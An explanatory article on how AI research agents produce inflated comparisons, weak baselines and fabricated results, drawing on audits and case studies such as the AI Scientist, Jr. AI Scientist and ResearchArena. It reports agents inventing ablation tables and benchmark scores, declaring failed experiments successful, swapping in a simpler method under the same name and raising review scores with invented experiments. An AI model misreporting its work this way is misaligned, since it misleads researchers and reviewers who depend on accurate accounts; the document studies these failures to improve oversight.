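# Inflated comparisons and weak baselines in papers written by AI research agents

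## What a fair comparison is, and how a research agent writes a paper

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that carries out research from the first idea to the finished paper with little or no human help. The best-known systems work in machine learning, where a typical paper proposes a new method and includes a table showing that it scores higher than an existing or simpler method, called the baseline. The difference in scores is the reported gain. Readers can rely on it only if the system ran a suitable baseline properly and copied the results into the table correctly.

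People who checked agent-written papers against the code and logs have often found discrepancies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 papers and found mismatches between the paper and its files in 5% to 77% of them, depending on the agent. Some papers listed results for baselines that the agent had never run.

### What makes a comparison fair

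The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control. An accuracy of 82% means little alone, because the dataset, model size and length of training all affect it. If the baseline shares those conditions, the remaining difference comes from the new method. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) calls a comparison fair when it neither overestimates nor underestimates either side. A weak baseline is outdated, badly tuned or wrongly implemented, so beating it is little evidence that the new method is better.

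In a fair comparison, both methods use the same training data, preprocessing and test, and the researcher does not use the test data to choose settings for either.

The methods being compared also need the same tuning effort. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a researcher fixes before training, and a method with badly chosen ones can look much worse than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) studied optimizers, the algorithms that update a language model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in an AdamW recipe that many of those papers had used, and this made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. After they tuned AdamW and ten rivals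 thoroughly, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times. Methods tuned with equal effort may still need different settings. One rival, Lion, worked best with a weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so using the same value for both would have handicapped one of them.

Systems given the same time budget may still use different amounts of compute. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of tools that automate machine learning, describes a comparison of three systems with the same time budget. For two of them, this was a hard limit on elapsed time. The third, the study's own, only checked the budget before continuing a loop, so it could overrun. Reporting the time each system actually used is enough to reveal this. Speed comparisons also need to account for accuracy, because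 many methods can trade accuracy for speed. McGreivy and Hakim found that machine-learning papers on fluid flow often compare a fast, rough neural network with a slow, precise conventional solver. The conventional solver would also be fast on a coarser grid, so they require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal runtime.

Scores also depend on chance. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so the same code gives different scores with different seeds. Repeating the run with several seeds shows how much the scores vary, and a gain smaller than that variation is weak evidence of a real improvement.

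Last, the baseline has to be a current competitor, because an old method can be the wrong baseline even when it is run perfectly. McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles that claimed machine learning had beaten a conventional solver, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had compared the two at unequal accuracy, used an inefficient solver, or both. When they repeated ten of the results with stronger baselines, the conventional solver won in seven. People wrote those articles, so weak baselines are not unique to AI agents. But the 79% is not a general rate for human-written papers, because it covers only one area of computational physics and rests on McGreivy and Hakim's own judgments.

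The agents in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues received written instructions that covered most of these conditions. They had to use at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, with the same compute and tuning as the new method, and intentionally weak baselines were forbidden. The instructions required only the same fixed seed for all methods, which makes a run repeatable but does not show how much the score varies from seed to seed. All three agents still tended to compare against older baselines, even where their own related-work sections mentioned newer ones.

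### The parts of a reported gain

A reported gain can be larger than the real improvement for several reasons at once, and it helps to keep them in separate accounts:

> reported gain = true gain + baseline shortfall + selection bonus + reporting error

Let $M$ be the average score of the new method over many seeds, $B^*$ the average score of a current baseline under fair conditions, and $B$ the average score of the baseline as the agent set it up. The true gain is $M - B^*$ and the shortfall is $B^* - B$. Let $S$ be the score difference between the runs the agent chose to report, and $R$ the difference printed in the paper. The selection bonus is $S - (M - B)$ and the reporting error is $R - S$. The four terms add up to $R$ whatever the values, so the equation assumes nothing about how agents behave.

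Here is a case with invented numbers. A new method averages 80.5% accuracy and a well-tuned current baseline averages 80.0%, so the true gain is 0.5 points. The agent runs the baseline with default settings and gets 78.8%, a shortfall of 1.2. It runs the new method with five seeds and keeps the best result, 81.3%, a bonus of 0.8. While writing the paper it copies 81.8% from the wrong file, an error of 0.5. The paper then reports a gain of 3.0 points:

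> 3.0 = 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5

Ordinary variation between seeds can produce the bonus of 0.8 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds is enough. If the agent had also kept the best of five baseline runs, with a similar spread, the two bonuses would have roughly cancelled.

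Any of the terms can be zero or negative. The third term is luck, which averages out over many papers unless there is selection, in which case it tends to be positive. When a paper expresses its gain as a ratio, the terms multiply instead of adding. In the work of Wen and colleagues, a shortfall of up to a factor of two could account for all of a claimed twofold speedup. If the agent ran no relevant baseline, the size of the shortfall is unknown. Reporting error here includes scores that measure something other than what the paper names, because the metric changed or test answers leaked into training.

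### From idea to finished paper

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and university researchers announced the AI Scientist in August 2024. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, put its cost at less than $15 a paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) presented version 2 in April 2025, and one of the papers it wrote scored above the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop. In March 2026, *Nature* published an article on both versions, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). Other organisations built their own systems, including the Autoscience Institute's Carl and FutureHouse's Robin and Kosmos (Undark, *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*).

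Both versions of the AI Scientist rely on an elaborate scaffold, the program around a language model that gives it tools, stages and instructions. By 2026 an elaborate scaffold was optional. Zhang and colleagues produced papers for about $9 each using the general coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, with little added beyond short written guidelines for each stage.

Research agents all go through much the same stages. The system first generates ideas and a plan for testing them. The plan names the baselines, so the comparison can be unfair before any code is written. In the first AI Scientist, people supplied a template, a small working program that already contained a baseline run. Version 2 writes its own code from the start, which gives it more freedom but also means that the same model builds both the baseline and the new method.

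The AI Scientist next checks whether the idea is new. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and the model then judges the novelty of its own idea. The check was lenient, passing 146 of 154 ideas in the runs that Lu and colleagues report with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the underlying model. When the search misses a relevant paper, a known idea looks new and the results table lacks a competitor it should have included.

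Next the system writes code and runs experiments. The first AI Scientist went through up to five rounds, revising its plan after each result. It could keep working on the new method in each round, but it was not required to do the same for the baseline. Lu and colleagues concede that because the system ran so few experiments per idea, it had difficulty controlling for parameter count, computation or runtime. They suspected that extra parameters partly explained the result in one of its better-looking papers, which added "style adapters" to a language model. Some other ideas let the model see the future text it was supposed to predict, which improved the score but made it meaningless. Sakana AI acknowledged in its announcement that the system could make "unfair comparisons to baselines".

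Version 2 added a stage that tunes the initial implementation before work on the main idea begins. This should reduce the shortfall but may not eliminate it, because the next stage keeps refining the new idea until the compute budget runs out.

The selection bonus enters when results are chosen, and version 2 automates much of that choice. The system explores a tree of experiments in which each node holds a script, its results and its plots. A language model picks the most promising nodes to develop, partly by their performance, and the best node at the end of each stage becomes the starting point of the next. As a safeguard, Yamada and colleagues have the system rerun the selected experiments with different seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. This corrects for the luck of a single run, but not for a search that has settled on a dataset or metric that happens to favour the new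 method. The Vector Institute notes that people also made selections for the papers that went to human reviewers, with the team picking the most promising work at each major stage.

Reporting error arises mostly in the write-up. Lu and colleagues initially prompted the first AI Scientist to always include ablation studies, which remove one component to see whether it matters. When it had not run any, it sometimes invented the whole table. They say they fixed this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed, although it still invented details such as the hardware. In another of its papers, the system described a change between two real results, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a 3.3% improvement, although lower was better on that measure. The actual gain was minus 3.3%, so the reporting error was 6.6 percentage points.

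The last step is an automated review. In the first AI Scientist, a language model received the text of the PDF and returned scores and a decision to accept or reject. Developers can use the reviews to improve a paper or to steer the next round of ideas. Both uses create optimization pressure, meaning that they favour outputs with higher scores. Such a reviewer cannot distinguish a true gain from a shortfall if the text describes both the same way. Sakana AI later reported that its automated reviewer gives higher ratings to papers produced with newer underlying models. These ratings are evidence that the manuscripts improved, but only indirect evidence that the experiments did.

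### Kinds of flaw, and what a reviewer can see

Auditors report three kinds of flaws. The first is a weak or missing baseline, where the agent compared its method with a poor baseline or never ran one that the claim needs. The second is a misreported number. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) divides these into fabricated numbers, which no run produced, and misattributed numbers, which a run did produce but which the paper assigns to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the agent's files for the printed value can expose a fabricated number but will usually miss a misattributed one, because the value is in the files. The third is overstated novelty, which means presenting a known idea as new. It does not enter the equation for the reported gain, since an old method can still beat its baseline in a fair comparison.

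Post-hoc selection means choosing runs, metrics or datasets after seeing the results. It does not fit neatly into one family. Every number may be real and correctly labelled, but the agent has left out other runs.

How much of this a reviewer can detect depends on what the reviewer sees. In manuscript-only review, a person or a model sees only the paper. Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, notes that this can hide details such as baseline tuning, the choice of seeds and failed runs. Artifact-aware review checks the paper against its code, logs and result files. Chen proposes that conferences do this by default, with software that reruns the experiments, checks how the code treats each baseline and writes a report on fairness for the human reviewers. So far this system is only a design. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that journals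 and conferences should audit the logs and code behind AI-written research.

Access to the files does not reveal every problem. In the invented example, a reviewer with the logs and code could find that the 81.8% came from the wrong file, that there were five runs where the paper showed one, and that the baseline used default settings. But the reviewer would have to run the tuned baseline to learn that those settings lowered the baseline's score by 1.2 points, because nobody had run it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note the same limit in their own tracing method, which can establish that the recorded files support a number, such as the 78.8% in the example, but not that the experiment behind it was sound.

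## Reruns and case reports on single systems

The system's developer, Sakana AI, gave the earliest account of these flaws in its 2024 announcement. It acknowledged that the system could make unfair comparisons, implement its ideas incorrectly, and make "critical errors when writing and evaluating results". For example, the system had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger, so it could draw the wrong conclusion from a comparison even when both numbers were right. As a partial remedy, Sakana AI stored every file the system executed so that the results could be reproduced, which makes errors easier to find but still requires someone to check for them.

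Lu and colleagues examined the system's paper on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. This was the paper that called a 3.3% loss an improvement. The numbers in its main table matched the logs exactly, and on one dataset the new method reduced the error by 12.8%, but the explanation for this gain was doubtful. The new network had two branches, one for the overall structure and one meant to pick up local detail from an enlarged input. The code used only the first two dimensions of the enlarged input, so in effect nothing had been enlarged. Lu and colleagues suspected that the gain came from having two branches that could specialise. The baseline had only one network, so a fairer comparison would have included a single network about as large as the two branches together.

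Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, still list incorrect implementations, a lack of methodological rigour and hallucinations among the system's common failures. They expect better models to remove many of the code problems, but warn that hallucinations could persist. They also found that papers improve with newer models, but the automated reviewer they used to judge this is lenient. It accepted about half of the 2025 papers that a conference had rejected. In an earlier experiment at another conference, the figure for human reviewers was 17%.

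### The Siegen evaluation

For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) installed and ran the first version of the system themselves. Beel and Baumgart work at the University of Siegen in Germany, and Kan at the National University of Singapore. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their results describe an older system.

Beel and colleagues' template trained an algorithm called FunkSVD to predict how people will rate films, using MovieLens-100k, a public set of 100,000 ratings. The team supplied two ideas for making such recommender systems use less energy, and the research agent generated ten more.

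Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. It wrote manuscripts about the other seven, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers in both the settings and the results. It labelled all twelve ideas novel, although several were well known, including micro-batching, which updates a model on small groups of examples. Beel and colleagues blame the novelty check, which matched keywords against search results and did not compare the ideas in any depth.

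The manuscripts had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. A system that does not find recent work cannot compare its method with it. Beel and colleagues add that the system had no access to recent baseline code. They propose connecting such systems to code repositories so that the systems can download and run current methods.

### The e-fold example

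One of the two supplied ideas, e-fold cross-validation, shows how a false comparison can arise. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data. In k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into k parts, called folds, and trains the model k times, leaving out a different fold each time. The estimate is the average error on the left-out folds. E-fold cross-validation saves computation by using fewer folds, and it chooses their number, e, during the experiment. Beel's group had proposed the method in 2024, so they knew what a correct result could look like.

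The system planned to test e at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2, so it tested neither the other values nor any rule for choosing between them. It still reported e-fold as superior, without rerunning k-fold cross-validation, the baseline needed to support that claim. The system added 818 characters to its code in the first of five coding rounds, and the length did not change in the other four, which suggests that it never attempted a serious repair.

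Beel and colleagues call the reported superiority impossible. E-fold cross-validation leaves the recommender system unchanged and estimates the same error as k-fold from fewer training runs, so at best it gives a similar estimate and saves energy. If two folds out of ten have a lower average error than all ten, those two folds were easier.

A fair test would have run full k-fold cross-validation with the same data and algorithm, then measured how far the e-fold estimate was from the k-fold estimate and how many training runs e-fold saved. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten folds give an average error of 0.940 and that e-fold stops after four with an average of 0.943. E-fold has saved six of the ten training runs, and its estimate is off by 0.003. Repeating this with other random splits and datasets would show whether the stopping rule is reliable or the first result was due to chance.

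This test need not have taken more compute than the missing baseline. If e-fold uses the first four of the same ten folds, its training runs are already part of the k-fold experiment, so one ten-fold run provides both results.

The manuscript also overstated the novelty of the idea. Semantic Scholar had papers on e-fold cross-validation, under that exact name, but the system cited none of them.

### A gain of one second

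In another manuscript, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was a lower prediction error and a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use had increased.

A one-second difference is less than 1% of the training time, and the same program can easily vary by that much between runs on the same computer. The manuscript gave no confidence interval and did not discuss whether the difference was significant or what the extra memory meant. Beel and colleagues also would have expected a method designed to save computation to become less accurate, but it became more accurate, and the manuscript did not explain why. A fair test would have timed both methods over many runs and measured their energy use directly.

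The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it was a weak safeguard. It criticised the use of a single small dataset, which was a limit of the template, and missed the flawed results. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten human-written papers, five of which human reviewers had accepted, and it rejected nine. Because it rejected nearly everything, its rejection of a paper is weak evidence that the paper is bad.

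### The student replication

In 2025, *AI Scientist in Practice* repeated much of the original evaluation with the same model, dataset and type of algorithm. Papoyan, a student at Siegen, did the work for a machine-learning course that Beel co-taught. Three of eight pipelines failed, compared with five of twelve in the original study. Papoyan assessed five of the system's ideas from general knowledge, without a systematic literature search, and judged all five to be already known. The system had labelled four of them as novel. Its papers had a median of four references, none published after 2019.

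The replication also included a reading of each of the five finished papers. None reported error bars, repeated runs with different seeds or significance tests, and none gave good reasons for its choice of hyperparameters. They still claimed savings in time or energy, better accuracy, or several of these.

Papoyan's descriptions also point to possible problems with the baselines. The template's baseline had fixed settings, including 50 latent factors, which are the learned numbers that describe each user and film. One paper tried several strengths of a penalty called L1 regularisation and highlighted the best. If the baseline stayed at its default settings, the new method had several attempts to the baseline's one. Another paper found that a calculated starting point, with 10 latent factors, worked better than a random one. Papoyan does not say how many factors the random version had. If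 it had 50, the number of factors changed along with the starting point, so the gain cannot be credited to the starting point alone.

Papoyan checked whether the numbers in each abstract matched the tables in the same paper, but does not report comparing the tables with the logs. The replication therefore cannot confirm or contradict the finding that four of seven manuscripts contained wrong numbers.

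Both Siegen studies are much better evidence of how comparisons go wrong than of how often they do. Four out of seven is 57%, but with such a small sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 90%. Even that interval assumes the manuscripts are a random sample of what the system might write, but they shared a template, a dataset and a research topic. Papoyan's similar failure rate suggests that the system behaves consistently under these conditions, but it is not evidence about other fields or newer models. Larger audits, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, are more useful for estimating rates in newer agents.

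A close reading can find errors that a large audit could miss. The e-fold result might pass a check of the printed numbers against the logs, because a run with e = 2 took place. A reader had to understand the method to see that the conclusion was impossible.

### Jr. AI Scientist

Developers can also see the drafts and failed runs that a finished paper leaves out. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Tokyo and what went wrong during its development. The system uses Claude Code, a more capable coding agent than the one in the Siegen studies. People give it a published paper and its code, and it tries to improve on the paper's method. This should make the baseline stronger, because the baseline is a recent method run with its original code.

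Two of the team's three baseline papers were about recognising images that belong to none of the classes a model knows, and the third was about detecting whether a text had been in a language model's training data. Miyai was the lead author of both image papers, so the team was well placed to notice invalid shortcuts.

Once the agent has a working version of its idea, it keeps revising the method until it beats the baseline, for up to 50 rounds. This stopping rule can produce a selection bonus. Suppose that none of the revisions makes any real difference, and that the baseline's score and the score of each revision are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the $n + 1$ scores is then equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that at least one of $n$ revisions beats the baseline is

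> $n / (n + 1)$

This is 83% after five rounds and 98% after fifty. Real revisions are not independent, and many make a method worse, so these are not estimates for Jr. AI Scientist. But they show why someone should test the winning version again on fresh data. Miyai and colleagues say the system may have found some of its solutions by chance, and that these might not work on other datasets.

There was also selection among ideas. For each baseline paper, the team generated about ten ideas, and only one succeeded. People filtered out some of the others, and the rest did not beat the baseline.

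Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems that also uses AI reviewers. The reviewers criticised the reliance on single runs and, for one paper, tests on only 100 to 500 images. They also objected that the papers compared each new method only with the baseline it had started from. Miyai and colleagues agree that this is not enough, but they think such systems cannot yet choose further methods and reproduce them accurately, so people would have to do it.

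Some of the gains during development were false. In the image experiments, the standard test code processes images from known classes and images from unknown classes in separate batches. The agent often wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the rest of its batch. Those statistics depend on which kind of image the batch contains, so they leak information about the answer. The advantage would disappear in real use, where the two kinds may arrive mixed. This counts as a reporting error in the equation for the reported gain. Miyai and colleagues say an expert in the field would spot the mistake at once, but they expect it to persist as coding agents improve.

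The team also checked three finished papers against the code and results. They found no leaked test data or citations to nonexistent papers, but they did find descriptions of additional experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions explicitly prohibited this. These appeared in the ablations and analysis, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results.

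Feedback from an automated reviewer made the problem worse. When the reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often invented some, and the paper's review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it the real results in a structured form, with a full description of each experiment, helped more. The system also converted the ablation results into tables automatically, which greatly reduced copying errors. Even with both measures, the agent still invented some experiments.

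Higher review scores did not mean more accurate papers. The system wrote 18 papers, six for each of three baselines, and the team chose the best of each six after inspecting the text, results and code. For one baseline, they chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.5. The higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims. This evidence comes from only one small group of papers.

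The exaggeration may come partly from the developers' instructions rather than the underlying model. In the prompt for feedback on drafts, the developers asked for a check for numerical mismatches and biased interpretations, but they also told the agent to make claims more compelling "instead of flagging claims as overstated". In another instruction, they told it to leave out any section on limitations.

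### Four attempts by Trehan and Chopra

Trehan and Chopra (2026) used a simpler scaffold in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the results, while Claude Code wrote the programs and drafted the paper. Three of the four attempts failed, and one led to a published paper. The failed attempts are useful because they show comparisons that readers would not normally see.

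One case concerned world models, in which an AI agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. The baseline was Dreamer, an established system. The coding agent rewrote Dreamer's code from the software library TensorFlow to PyTorch after reading an instruction to follow modern practice. In the process it replaced the real rewards with zeros, so the part of the system that learns from rewards had nothing to learn. The baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the coding agent still tested its new method against it.

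To see how misleading this could have been, set the established score at 100, so that the broken baseline scores 5. If a new method had scored 10, a paper could have claimed to double the baseline's performance, although the new method would have been far worse than a working Dreamer:

> reported gain of 5 = true gain of −90 + baseline shortfall of 95

No such paper appeared. The new method was also broken, because a coding error prevented it from learning from the signal it was supposed to use. The evaluation agent rated the implementation poor and called for a complete rewrite.

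In another attempt, the coding agent was supposed to test a method that combined a world model with a search through possible future actions. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. The agent then switched to a simpler method under the same name. If the simpler method had beaten its baseline, the paper would have credited the gain to an algorithm that nobody had tested.

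The comparison could not have shown a gain in any case. It measured how often the player met with disaster in FrozenLake, a simple grid game in which the player must avoid holes. Both the new method and the baseline had rates close to zero, which left no room for improvement. The agent also ran the experiment with only one seed. The evaluation agent noticed the change of method and the uninformative test.

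In the remaining failed attempt, the coding agent produced a reduced prototype and kept returning to an outdated software library, despite instructions to use another one.

Trehan and Chopra report that the models repeatedly declared success when an experiment had clearly failed. They trace this partly to the evaluation step, which relied on the coding agent's summaries rather than the raw logs. If a summary left out a failure, the evaluator could miss it, and the error could pass into the paper. They recommend checking the original data during evaluation. They also suspect that training on human ratings makes models too agreeable and optimistic, but they did not test this.

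The successful attempt started with a method for detecting jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The method measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varied, on the assumption that jailbreaks would produce inconsistent answers. According to the plan, it would clearly outperform a simpler measure of consistency. When the method failed, the agent in charge of revisions turned the project into a study of the failure. The resulting paper reported that the method missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks and that simpler baselines did better. It was one of 48 papers that Agents4Science accepted from 254 valid submissions.

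The revised plan included the hypothesis that the method would do worse than simple baselines on the benchmark where it had already failed, so the result there is a weak test of it. The paper's finding that the method also did worse than baselines on another benchmark is better evidence.

Before the paper was accepted, Trehan and Chopra edited its text with Claude Code in two rounds, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. The first automated drafts had emphasised positive results and played down serious limitations, even though some experimental output was degenerate and some results were not statistically significant.

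## Audits of whole collections of agent-written papers

To estimate how often comparisons go wrong, researchers have had agents write papers in bulk and then checked them all the same way. Three such audits appeared between May 2025 and October 2026. All three found many papers with results that no experiment supports, but only the two from 2026 provide much evidence about baselines.

### Eight tasks out of ten

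Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, collected 201 research tasks from workshops at three machine-learning conferences. They report that coding agents often produce fabricated or invalid results, for example in 80% of cases, but that figure comes from only ten tasks.

Chen and colleagues used the full set of tasks to test how well language models generate ideas and proposals, which takes no experiments. For the experiments, they chose ten tasks by hand, all from workshops at one 2025 conference and most about trustworthy AI. One agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on all ten, and in eight it reported results from synthetic or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that 80% rate runs from about 44% to 97%, and the result is weak evidence about other agents or newer models.

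In one case, a human reviewer thought the paper's R² values, which measure how much of the variation in the data a model explains, were unrealistic. The log showed that the agent had failed to get the experiment to run and had generated simulated results instead. Chen and colleagues found that this often followed a runtime error or missing software, and that it persisted when they explicitly told the agent not to fabricate anything. If no run produced a score for the new method or the baseline, the reported gain is entirely fabricated.

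Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flagged the eight cases with access to the code and logs as well as the paper. Ten human experts also reviewed papers, but they relied mainly on the text and caught fewer fabricated numbers because they could only notice values that looked wrong. One expert objected that random sampling should score about 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. Random sampling is usually a baseline. If it was one here, the invented score made the reported gain smaller, which would mean that fabricated numbers don't always favour the new method.

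Chen and colleagues also compared version 2 of the AI Scientist with their own scaffold, MLR-Agent, on the same ten tasks. The two models searched each paper for errors, and human annotators then checked the evidence. More than half of each system's papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that were missing from the code. Almost all of the AI Scientist's papers had both problems. The annotators examined only what the models had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but would not have found errors that both models missed.

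The two model judges disagreed about the quality of the research. On a scale of 1 to 10, Gemini's scores for soundness averaged 5.0 for the AI Scientist and 2.0 for MLR-Agent, while Claude's averaged 2.4 and 5.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also run MLR-Agent's experiments, so it may have scored its own work more generously, but two judges and twenty papers are too few to tell.

Chen and colleagues did not count weak or missing baselines. Their 80% concerns invented results only.

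### Mismatches in 117 papers

Zhang and colleagues audited their larger collection a year later, in an experiment they call ResearchArena. Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, or 39 papers per agent. Two of the researchers inspected every paper together with its code, logs and result files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
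|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan not carried out | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Average hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

In the first row, Zhang and colleagues counted a paper as a mismatch if it reported wrong numbers, named a component that the code lacked, or gave different settings from those the agent had used.

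Some mismatches were plain fabrication. For a paper on adapting image models to new conditions, Kimi Code wrote the benchmark scores directly into its program, which then generated the results of individual runs by sampling around those scores. Other analyses in the paper had no code or logs. Claude Code's mismatches were usually narrower. For example, it claimed to have tested compiler settings on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20.

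Codex had few mismatches partly because it attempted less. One of its papers tested one image model on one small dataset. Zhang and colleagues call experiments like this underpowered, or too limited to support the paper's conclusions. They also used the term for stochastic comparisons with only one random seed. Some agents may have used one seed because the researchers had asked them for a fixed seed, even though reviewers were told to check whether there were several.

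Kimi Code, by contrast, planned the most experiments and spent the least time. Total time per planned experiment was about 74 minutes for Claude Code, 72 for Codex and 19 for Kimi Code. The total includes writing, so these figures are not the lengths of the experiments, but they fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation that Kimi Code planned more than it could carry out.

### Baselines in the same papers

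The table does not give a rate for bad baselines. A made-up baseline score counts as a mismatch, and a baseline that was planned but is missing from the code counts as a plan not carried out. Both rows also include many errors unrelated to baselines.

Zhang and colleagues say that Kimi Code reported some baselines it had never run, and they cite a paper on scheduling work for computer processors as an example. But their appendix says only that this paper's code does not match its method, and does not mention a baseline that was never run. Their claim may still be right, but it lacks a worked example.

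The appendix has a clearer case of a missing baseline. Claude Code wrote a paper on how the steps of a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another, but it neither cited nor compared against ShapleyPipe, a very similar existing work. Without that comparison, the paper could not show that its approach was new or better.

Reviewers with access to the files still gave this paper an average of 5.33 out of 10, well above the 4.60 average for Claude Code's papers. Checking the numbers against the logs cannot reveal a competing method that the agent never considered. A reviewer can find one only by knowing the literature or searching it. Zhang and colleagues had told these reviewers to make at least five searches for earlier work.

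Codex copied its results into its papers far more faithfully than Kimi Code, but like the other agents, it preferred older baselines. Zhang and colleagues do not quantify this preference, so it is unclear how many papers it affected or whether one agent was worse than the others.

### Scores with and without the files

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer given only the manuscript, scored Claude Code's papers 5.45 out of 10 on average, Codex's 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24. Zhang and colleagues also used it to score 200 human-written submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Weighted by the conference's acceptance rate, the human submissions averaged 5.42, about the same as Claude Code's papers.

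But the measure barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. Submissions the conference accepted averaged only 0.25 points more than those it rejected. The gap in the human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points, although some of that gap is inevitable because the conference used those scores to make its decisions. Zhang and colleagues also read the automated reviews and found that they recommended accepting 52% of the human-written papers the conference had rejected, but only 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's.

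In the artifact-aware review, all three agents scored every paper with access to its code and logs. The averages fell to 4.60 for Claude Code, 4.51 for Codex and 3.38 for Kimi Code. After their own inspection, the researchers judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

The two reviews differed in both their reviewers and their access to the files. Codex was harsh, averaging 2.9 across all papers, while Kimi Code was lenient, averaging 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, the averages would have risen to 6.2, 5.7 and 5.0. A cleaner test would have had the same reviewers score each paper both without and with the files.

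Some patterns are harder to explain by the change of reviewers alone. Codex, which had the fewest mismatches, lost 0.42 points, about half as much as the other two. Kimi Code's papers on topics that need graphics processors (GPUs) scored higher than its other papers with the manuscript-only reviewer, 4.32 against 4.12, but lower with the reviewers that had access to the files, 3.19 against 3.69. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write polished papers in fields such as computer vision but have more trouble running the experiments correctly.

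The agents were unreliable reviewers even with the files. Their instructions made unsupported results grounds for rejection, and the files supported only 20 of the compiler paper's 87 benchmark programs, but the agents still gave the paper an average score of 5.33. The human inspection was therefore needed to check the automated one.

To test whether better hardware would help, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight GPU topics on Nvidia's H100 processors, with three new papers on each topic and a budget matched to the original runs. The average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Scores rose on three topics, stayed the same on one and fell on four. They conclude that the agent's experimental design was the bottleneck. This is plausible for Codex, since it planned small experiments. But they did not repeat the test with Kimi Code or Claude Code, and they compared review scores rather than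 mismatch rates, so it remains unclear whether more computing power would reduce fabrication by an agent that plans too much.

### Follow-ups to scientific papers

The most recent audit covers computational work in physics, chemistry and related fields. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This produced 15 research problems. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, for a total of 135 papers.

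The agents received the original paper with its code and data, had internet access and faced no time limit. The researchers could restart an agent that stopped before finishing, for up to five rounds. Beel and colleagues had pointed to the lack of recent baseline code as a weakness of the first AI Scientist, but these agents usually had the code of the method they were supposed to improve.

Lee and colleagues judged each submission on integrity, completeness and whether it met the scientist's standard for success. The agents could read all the requirements before they began. Claude Opus 5 drafted the requirements from the scientists' proposals, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Several of these made the comparisons fairer:

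- For a study of colour perception, the draft compared the main hypothesis with one alternative. The final version had five alternatives, and the agent had to judge the hypothesis against whichever of them performed best.
- For a materials problem, the new method and the baseline had to use exactly the same training data.
- One chemistry problem was to reduce the number of random vectors that a training method needs. If the agent also changed the distribution of these vectors, it had to test a baseline with the same change. Otherwise the paper could credit the new method with a gain that the old one would have shared.

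None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only three agents had any submission that passed it. The last two columns of the table show how many submissions, out of 15, had each fault.

| Agent | Passed integrity, out of 15 | Integrity criteria met | Misreported baseline results | Misleading comparisons or conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
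| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 0 | 3 |
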